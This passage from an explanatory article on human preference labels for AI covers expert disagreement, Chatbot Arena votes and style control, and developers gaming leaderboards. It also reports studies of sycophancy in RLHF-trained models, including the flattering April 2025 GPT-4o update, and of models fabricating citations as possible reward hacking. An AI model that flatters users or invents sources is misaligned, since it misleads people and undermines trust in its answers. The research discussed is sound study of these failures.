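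HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, uses physicians, who are closer to what most people mean by experts. They decide whether an answer meets a written criterion, for example on referring a patient to emergency care. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, compared with 28.6% for the research reports. But they accepted 77% of the time, so two of them deciding at random at that rate would disagree on only about 35% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.36, lower than the 0.43 for the research reports.

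Differences in the physicians' leniency explain only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and excluding the votes of seven physicians with unusual standards lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, though they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged.

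Missing information made more difference. When a conversation left out relevant context or used ambiguous wording, the odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high as in clear cases. Unsettled medical evidence had no effect. Physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty, but they may each fill in a missing detail about the patient differently. Missing information still explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, most of which remains unexplained.

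Experts may not agree strongly even on narrow questions. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts checked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against lists of specific criteria and reached a kappa of 0.59. Of the three LLM judges that used smaller or older models than today's best, two agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other, at about 0.60.

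### Reasons for disagreement

Better experts would solve the problem if experts disagreed mainly because some of them missed errors. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why raters had clearly disagreed on pairs of answers from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a similar dataset from the chip company Nvidia. They read 100 such pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of ten reasons, and three of the researchers then classified 50 more from each. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a disagreement can have several reasons.

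| Reason for the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Artistic taste, as with poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the explanation | 10% | 10% |
| Caution about safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model can do what the user asks | 4% | 4% |
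| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common reason for disagreement in both datasets. Raters as a group tend to favor longer answers, but individuals differ in how much detail they want. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect personal preference rather than rater mistakes. Expertise would do little to settle these disagreements, because a rater who knows more about necklaces could still prefer either a 50-word gift recommendation or a 350-word one.

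The share for errors may be too low. The researchers could count an error as a reason only if they noticed it themselves, and errors in confident prose are easy to miss. They also disagreed about the reasons fairly often, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

Reward models tend not to reflect these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined 1-to-5 ratings. It predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two answers when raters agreed on which was better, and 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A chatbot trained with this reward model would learn one group's taste in length or format almost as strongly as a preference everyone shared.

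### A task on which the crowd did well

Crowd workers can match an expert on tasks that suit them. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. A specialist then labeled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The specialist agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous.

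The workers' majority ratings were better than their individual ratings. Kappa averaged 0.65 between the specialist and individual workers but only 0.47 between pairs of workers, which suggests that many of the workers' mistakes were independent.

Agreement also depended on the wording of the question. In an early trial, workers answered one broad question about each comment and agreed only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18. The researchers replaced it with two yes-or-no questions, one on whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and one on whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha.

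The workers labeled short comments rather than judging AI answers, and everything they needed was on the screen, whereas a rater checking a drug dose would need outside knowledge. The workers also spoke German and had passed a qualifying test. The result also depends on one specialist's judgment of 120 comments about a politically divisive subject.

### Comparing answers and scoring them

Labels may also improve if raters compare two answers instead of scoring each one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 practicing lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a negotiation strategy or analyzing a court filing. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. On some tasks, the lawyers scored each document with a detailed checklist, or rubric, that other legal experts had written.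 On the rest, they chose the better of two documents.

When lawyers compared documents, they picked the higher-level one 66.9% of the time. With the rubric, the higher-level document got the better score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 minutes for a rubric.

The advantage of comparisons over rubric scores grew when the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task. The order produced by pooled comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, while the order produced by pooled rubric scores had an average correlation of only 0.150. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels, enough for a majority to be right more than 90% of the time if the judgments are independent and each is right two thirds of the time. The rubric scores provided less information to pool, because documents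 from different levels received the same points on about three quarters of the individual criteria.

However, the higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so lawyers who preferred longer documents would have looked like good judges. To test for this effect, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker document in 300 pairs so that it was longer than the excellent one. Lawyers who had judged the original pairs then judged the new ones, and the share choosing the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

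The researchers estimated the effect of length with two equations:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

L is the advantage associated with being longer, and Q is the advantage associated with everything else. Solving the equations gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about two thirds of the original advantage over guessing was associated with length. At equal length, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent document about 57% of the time.

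That is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, although length may have helped the rubric scores too. Longer legal documents may also be better because they cover more exceptions, and rewriting a document to make it longer can change its quality in other ways. The intended levels are an imperfect standard because they record what the researchers told Claude to write, not how good the result was. The experiment is good evidence that lawyers' comparisons detect differences these rubrics miss, but weaker evidence that those differences are in legal quality.

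Comparisons and scores can also give different results. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Annotators scored individual answers from 1 to 7 and separately chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs.

Most of the conflicts involved ties. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a winner and the other a tie, while in 14% they produced opposite winners. Some conflict would have arisen even with a single method, since one annotator's choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half a match. The two answers also came from the same model and were often similar in quality. Still, of the pairs where both methods produced a winner, about a third had opposite winners.

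Whether people scored or compared answers also affected the evaluation of reward models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. They then measured the win rate of the selected answers against those of a fixed rival model. When people compared answers directly, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people scored each answer separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. Training on comparisons therefore had a clear advantage only when people also evaluated the answers by comparison.

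## Public votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask a question, compare two AI answers and vote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023. They later renamed it LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. The voters are untrained volunteers, and Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. AI companies quote their Arena scores when they launch models.

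### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types a prompt and reads answers side by side from two models, which the site picks and labels only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can ask follow-up questions before voting for one of the answers, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation is unlikely to affect it.

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to its votes, because counting wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. This is the same formula that connects reward models to labels, but here it gives a score to each model instead of each answer. The scores are on a scale like that of chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between them, and a model with a 20-point lead should win 53%.

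Voters know what they wanted from an answer better than any hired rater can. But people often ask questions because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice a false one.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

In August 2024, many users wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. The research group that ran the site offered an explanation in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, which introduced "style control". The method adds four differences between the two answers to the regression:

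P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Here β_A and β_B are the models' adjusted scores, before conversion to the chess-like scale. The z terms are the differences in length, headers, bold text and lists, and each γ is the weight of one difference in the vote. Each z is first calculated as (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), where f is the count of a feature. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then put the four measures on a common scale so that their weights were comparable.

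The regression can separate the models' scores from the style weights because a model's answers vary in length and formatting from one vote to the next. If models win more often when their answers are longer than their rivals', the length weight rises. A model's adjusted score predicts how the model would do against answers of the same length and format.

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. At that weight, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises a model's chance of beating an otherwise evenly matched model from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

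The top model stayed first after the adjustment, but several others changed rank substantially. The table shows the models' ranks on all prompts and on a subset that LMSYS classed as hard.

| Model | All prompts, before | All prompts, after | Hard prompts, before | Hard prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
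| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

These changes don't show that the adjusted ranking is better. Style control removes a bias if voters like long answers for their own sake, but it takes away credit a model has earned if long answers win because they cover more of what the voter asked. A positive weight for length is consistent with both explanations. LMSYS acknowledges the problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer longer and more accurate.

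An experiment could settle the matter by changing an answer's style while keeping its content the same. Yang and colleagues came close to this with their lengthened legal documents, but the documents' content changed too.

### Adjusted rankings and capability tests

If style merely distracts voters, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to the results of tests that don't involve voters. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested this on Compar:IA, a similar arena that the French government opened in October 2024. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA.

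The study covered 116 models and 137,293 votes in French that named a winner. For each vote, it measured only the text that the voter could see. It put formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure into one regression. The figures below show how much the odds of winning rose when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

| Feature | Change in the odds of winning |
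|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% |
| Bold text | +11.0% |
| Length | +8.3% |
| Headers | +6.8% |
| Emoji | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +2.4% |
| Lists | +1.7% (could be chance) |

Variety of vocabulary is the share of distinct words within each stretch of 50 words, so it barely depends on length. It may reflect precise terms for the subject as much as good writing. The other figures are harder to interpret because the features tend to occur together. Bold text, for instance, had an effect of 27.0% when it was the only feature in the regression.

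Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. Its effect was 15.8% when people voted after one question and 3.1% when they voted after two or more. People may rely less on formatting once they have read more of a model's work, but those who keep talking to a chatbot may also differ from those who vote after one question.

Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and its GPT-5.3 rose 43. Zilinskas and colleagues then compared the rankings with seven capability tests. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that both rankings put the models in the same order.

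| Capability test | Models compared | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
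| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation with every test. Each drop could be due to chance, so the table doesn't show that the adjustment made the ranking worse. But a large improvement is unlikely, at least on the broadest index, where the 95% interval for the change in correlation runs from −0.079 to +0.054.

The comparison leaves out some of the models that matter most, including GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, which had no matching results on the Epoch index. On the live French leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. The tests also focus heavily on science, mathematics and coding, so an adjusted ranking might be a better guide to accuracy in everyday answers without matching these tests any more closely. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing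 both rankings, which seems right while nobody knows how much of the style effect is bias.

### Where votes and benchmarks part ways

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller comparison with more detail about individual models. Ten AI agents each started with the same base model, a language model that has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant, and trained it into a chatbot. Visitors to an AI conference and to a website then compared the ten chatbots in blind votes like those on Chatbot Arena.

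The researchers also ran the chatbots on benchmarks. NVIDIA, which made the base model, had trained its own assistant from it, and this gave them a fixed point for comparison:

progress = 100 × (chatbot's score − base model's score) / (NVIDIA assistant's score − base model's score)

Each chatbot's overall progress was its median over 12 capability benchmarks. Across the ten chatbots, overall progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.72 with style control. With only ten chatbots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9 by the usual approximation.

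The correlation between Arena ratings and benchmark scores varied greatly by benchmark. It was highest for WildBench (0.95) and Arena-Hard (0.85), in which an LLM judge rates chat answers. These two benchmarks are the least independent checks on the ratings, because the judge and the voters may favor the same style. For two sets of competition mathematics problems, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.30, neither clearly different from zero.

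Voters favored longer answers here too. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that named a winner. That share was 57% when the two answers were close in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

Some of that preference was probably sensible. The chatbot with the best score on the AIME 2026 mathematics test placed eighth of ten with voters. It reasoned at length before answering, out of the voter's sight, and in 8.6% of its answers the reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the site had to ask it for a final answer. The chatbot in last place often gave very short replies, and a fifth of its answers were under 150 characters. A person who asks for an analysis and gets a single sentence has good reason to vote for the other answer, and many of the benchmarks missed this defect.

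Huang and colleagues used style control for their main ranking, as Arena has done by default since May 2025. Their scoring, modeled on Arena's, counts a "both are bad" vote as a tie, giving each model half a win. A ranking made this way can't show whether voters find any of the models acceptable.

### Voters' rising standards

The "both are bad" button is informative in its own right. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes between models that had not changed during that time, such as dated versions that companies promise not to change.

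For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose for all 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network address, which the researchers used to track individual voters, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the increase.

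People became harder to please, but their choices between the two answers hardly changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes in which people chose a winner showed no trend.

People may have begun to ask harder questions, which can't be checked because the public data don't include the prompts. But Chen and colleagues found the same rise among easy English prompts and within each of the seven most common languages. They think people judge a model against their experience of AI in general, so their standards rise as the technology improves. Votes across the whole site fit this idea. An average model from August 2024 would have beaten an average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet the share of "both are bad" votes barely moved, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

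This favors comparisons over scores. A developer who mixes "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from 2023 and 2024 combines two different standards, whereas "A is better than B" meant much the same in both years. But steady comparisons show only that the votes are consistent, not that they track quality, since voters could have had the same bias throughout.

### Citations that don't support the answer

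Readers can see at a glance that an answer cites sources, but they have to open the links to find out whether the sources support it. Citations are therefore a good test of whether voters respond to the appearance of quality or to quality itself.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a separate tab on the Chatbot Arena site to collect 12,652 votes on chatbots that search the web. They added the number of citations to the Bradley–Terry regression, as LMSYS had done with length. Answers with more citations won more often. Citations had a weight of 0.209, compared with 0.334 for length.

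For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model compare each claim with the web page it cited. Citations that supported the claim had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. If two models are otherwise even, a model with one standard deviation more supporting citations would win about 57% of votes, and the same is true for irrelevant citations.

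This is only a correlation, and both weights may partly reflect a preference for answers that make more claims, which have more room for citations of every kind. The "irrelevant" group also includes pages on a related subject and claims that go slightly beyond their source, which some voters might accept even after checking. Still, if voters regularly opened the links, supporting citations should have had a clear advantage over irrelevant ones.

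A model trained to please such voters might learn to add citations whether or not they are real. Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs of this in a preregistered study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* ("Reward hacking" means doing well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself.) He put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 models, which were the base model and three later training stages from each of three families.

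The base models cited sources in 5% to 21% of their answers, and the finished models in 76% to 84%. Most of the increase came before any training on preference labels. Models that had learned only from example answers already cited sources in 55% to 67% of their answers. The next stage, which used preference labels, added another 17 to 21 percentage points.

When the prompt didn't mention sources, about 34% of answers from the trained models contained at least one fabricated citation. The figure rose to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. Length explains only a small part of this rise, since the figure was 45% when the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources.

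Naboulsi also built a simple judge that scored answers on four surface features, such as the number of citations and whether they followed a normal format. It never checked whether a source existed. It preferred a finished model's answer to a base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 52%, and almost all of those pairs were ties, so the judge's preference depended almost entirely on the number of citations. Miroyan and colleagues' voters also favored answers with more citations, which makes it more plausible that human raters would reward a model for adding them.

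Naboulsi's verdict on whether the reward causes the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". He had predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on questions whose real sources are obscure, but it rose no faster there than on questions with famous sources. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, and a model that must name two sources but cannot produce real ones will invent them. His automated checker also had an estimated accuracy of only 72% against labels he made by hand. Testing for a causal link would require training the same model with different rewards.

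### How often experts disagree with the votes

Surge AI reviewed 500 Chatbot Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells labels by expert raters, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with free votes from the public. In one vote it disagreed with, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area.

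Surge's 52% figure is hard to interpret because the company's post doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties. If there were no ties, random votes would have disagreed with the reviewers about 50% of the time, so the public would have done no better than guessing. That seems to underestimate the public. In a check of 100 votes from Search Arena, three experts agreed with the voter 68% of the time, excluding ties. However, some of the researchers who ran that check also created Chatbot Arena, so they had an interest in finding the votes reliable.

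Ties may account for much of the difference if Surge counted a disagreement whenever one side chose a tie and the other picked a winner, as in the 50.1% figure for MultiPref's experts. Surge's examples show that wrong answers sometimes win, but its percentage is weak evidence of how often they do.

### When developers aim at the votes

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. The launch announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), gave an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta released. In a statement that Willison also quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

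LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena also said it would test the released version and tighten its rules.

A developer can also raise its published score by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) traced 27 private Meta models on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

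Picking the best score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus some error, and the highest score probably belongs to a version with a lucky error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then on average the best of N identical versions scores

true score + c_N × σ

where c_N is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the scores' margins of error overlap, which is correct. The margins, of about 21 points either way, imply a σ of about 11, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable.

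But the overlap doesn't remove the problem, because a developer can choose the version that scored highest by luck. With a standard deviation of 11 points, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 22 points too high. Arena estimates the bonus at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as the released model receives new votes. Singh and colleagues reported a much larger gain from a simulation, roughly 100 points from ten versions, but Arena objected that they had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. Singh and colleagues also give a smaller figure, about 50 points from 20 versions.

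A developer choosing among privately tested versions can select for more than luck. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which had done well in the company's internal tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is a fair answer if the version voters like best is the best one. But if voters reward length and bold text for their own sake, private testing helps a developer find the version with the longest answers and the most bold text.

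The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues described it as an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. It promised that when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

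Developers can also train on what Arena users type. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an LLM judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its results correlate closely with Arena's.

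*RSI Arena* reports a more direct test with human voters. After the first round, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days of training. In a new round of voting, eight of the ten chatbots narrowed their gap to NVIDIA's assistant, even with style control. Their benchmark progress changed by a median of only two points, and the chatbots that gained more with voters did not tend to gain more on the benchmarks (a correlation of −0.19). Some of the gains probably came from fixing real faults, such as the one-sentence replies of the chatbot that had finished last. Another chatbot gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

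## User approval and the flattering GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can mark any answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Like a vote on Chatbot Arena, the mark is a preference label from the person who asked the question. In April 2025, OpenAI gave these marks a new role in training GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. This fault is called *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

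### What OpenAI added to the reward

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

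The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

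OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account gives the weights of the signals or any test scores, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Why the tests didn't stop the release

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who were given the new model with those of everyone else, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but none of the tests required for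 a launch measured sycophancy.

The user data was encouraging, but a few testers were uneasy. OpenAI went with the user data and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor way to judge this update. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the new training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well on the test whether or not it had become more useful. The expert testers provided a more independent check, but they had only an impression to weigh against the test's quantitative results.

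The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. On Sunday, after seeing how the updated model behaved, OpenAI changed its standing instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would treat behavior problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before a launch. In its earlier account, OpenAI had also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training.

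### How a slight lean becomes a strong habit

Suppose raters choose an answer that compliments the user over an otherwise equal answer 55% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a compliment is then worth ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2 points of reward. That sounds negligible. But RLHF doesn't reproduce the raters' 55–45 split. It pushes the model towards answers with higher rewards, held back only by the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training gives an answer y the probability

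π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing that answer, r(y) is its reward, and ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose the starting model compliments the user in 20% of its answers (odds of 1 to 4) and β is 0.1. If compliments are independent of everything else that earns reward, training multiplies those odds by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The new odds are about 1.85 to 1, so about 65% of answers contain a compliment. With the same rater preferences but β at 0.05, the figure would be about 93%.

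More generally, as 1/β increases, the average of any trait changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with the reward among the model's current answers. In the example, this covariance is 0.2 × p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers with a compliment. At the start, when p is 20%, the share rises at a rate of 3.2 percentage points per unit of 1/β. The rate peaks at 5 points when p is 50%, then falls as answers without compliments become rare.

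A trait can also spread without anybody liking it if it covaries with a trait that raters do like. For example, if agreeable answers tend to be longer and raters like length, training for length will also make answers more agreeable.

Random mistakes in the labels do less harm. If a share ε of the labels flips at random, a preference of p turns into

p′ = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

Flipping 20% of labels lowers a 70% preference for the accurate answer to 62%, and its reward bonus from 0.85 to 0.49. The accurate answer still earns more reward, as it does whenever the share of flipped labels, ε, is below one half, and a developer can partly compensate for the smaller bonus with a smaller β. The noise also weakens the preference for compliments, from 55% to 53%, but doesn't reverse it.

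Similar arithmetic suggests how a new signal could have made GPT-4o more flattering. In an invented example, the main signal subtracts 0.3 points for flattery and the thumbs ratings add 0.5. With weights of 80% and 20%, flattery lowers the overall score by 0.14 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, it raises the score by 0.02. If 20% of answers were flattering before training and β were 0.1, training would leave flattery in 6% of answers in the first case and 23% in the second. Real training stops before it reaches this ideal result, but the example shows why a company might miss the effect of a modest change in weights.

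*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when biased labels lead to this kind of growth. A majority of raters in favor of agreement isn't always enough. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, raters prefer the answer that agrees with a mistaken user by 55 to 45, and in the tenth they reject it by 95 to 5. The agreeing answer's reward is 0.2 points higher in each of the nine pairs and 2.9 points lower in the tenth, so on average it is about 0.1 points lower. Weak training on these labels would make the model less sycophantic. Stronger training could reverse that result, because it depends increasingly on the few answers with the highest rewards.

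### What the labels reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people prefer answers that agree with the user. The Anthropic researchers used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset labeled by crowd workers. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, though workers also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A 56–44 preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24, so the 0.2 in the example above is realistic.

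When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select answers and to train a model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also added an explicit request for truthful answers to the text that the reward model scored, and the answers selected this way were more truthful. The reward model therefore had information about truth that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

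The same process occurs with answer length, which is easier to measure. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for much of the rise in reward during RLHF. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over models trained only on example answers.

The latest analysis of labels comes from Meta. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Sharma and colleagues' single "matches the user's beliefs" feature did not make this distinction. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer. The last two columns give the difference between "more" and "less" for two kinds of claim.

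| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the Community Alignment dataset, people from five countries compared answers and showed almost no preference for those that agreed with the user. In the other two datasets, the preference is modest and often appears where agreeing is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

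Even a modest preference for agreement in the labels can create a strong incentive in training. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time on Chatbot Arena, which would be worth 0.36 points of reward. In the compliment example, a bonus of that size would raise the trait from 20% of answers to 90%. Some of the bonus surely reflects other strengths of the agreeable answers, such as being correct. But a reward model may not separate those strengths from agreement, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that labels on valid claims could teach a general link between agreement and reward. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is also hard to explain as a preference for correct answers.

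Shapira and colleagues measured the incentive directly in publicly available reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The researchers then generated several ordinary answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others.

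The reward models favored correction on most questions, but not reliably. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. If they're right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users are especially risky labels, since they come from the person who asked.

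### Sycophancy that comes earlier in training

Preference labels can't explain all sycophancy, because models show a good deal of it before they are trained on those labels. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training, starting with the base model. The final version of each model may include further training. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

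| Test | Model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
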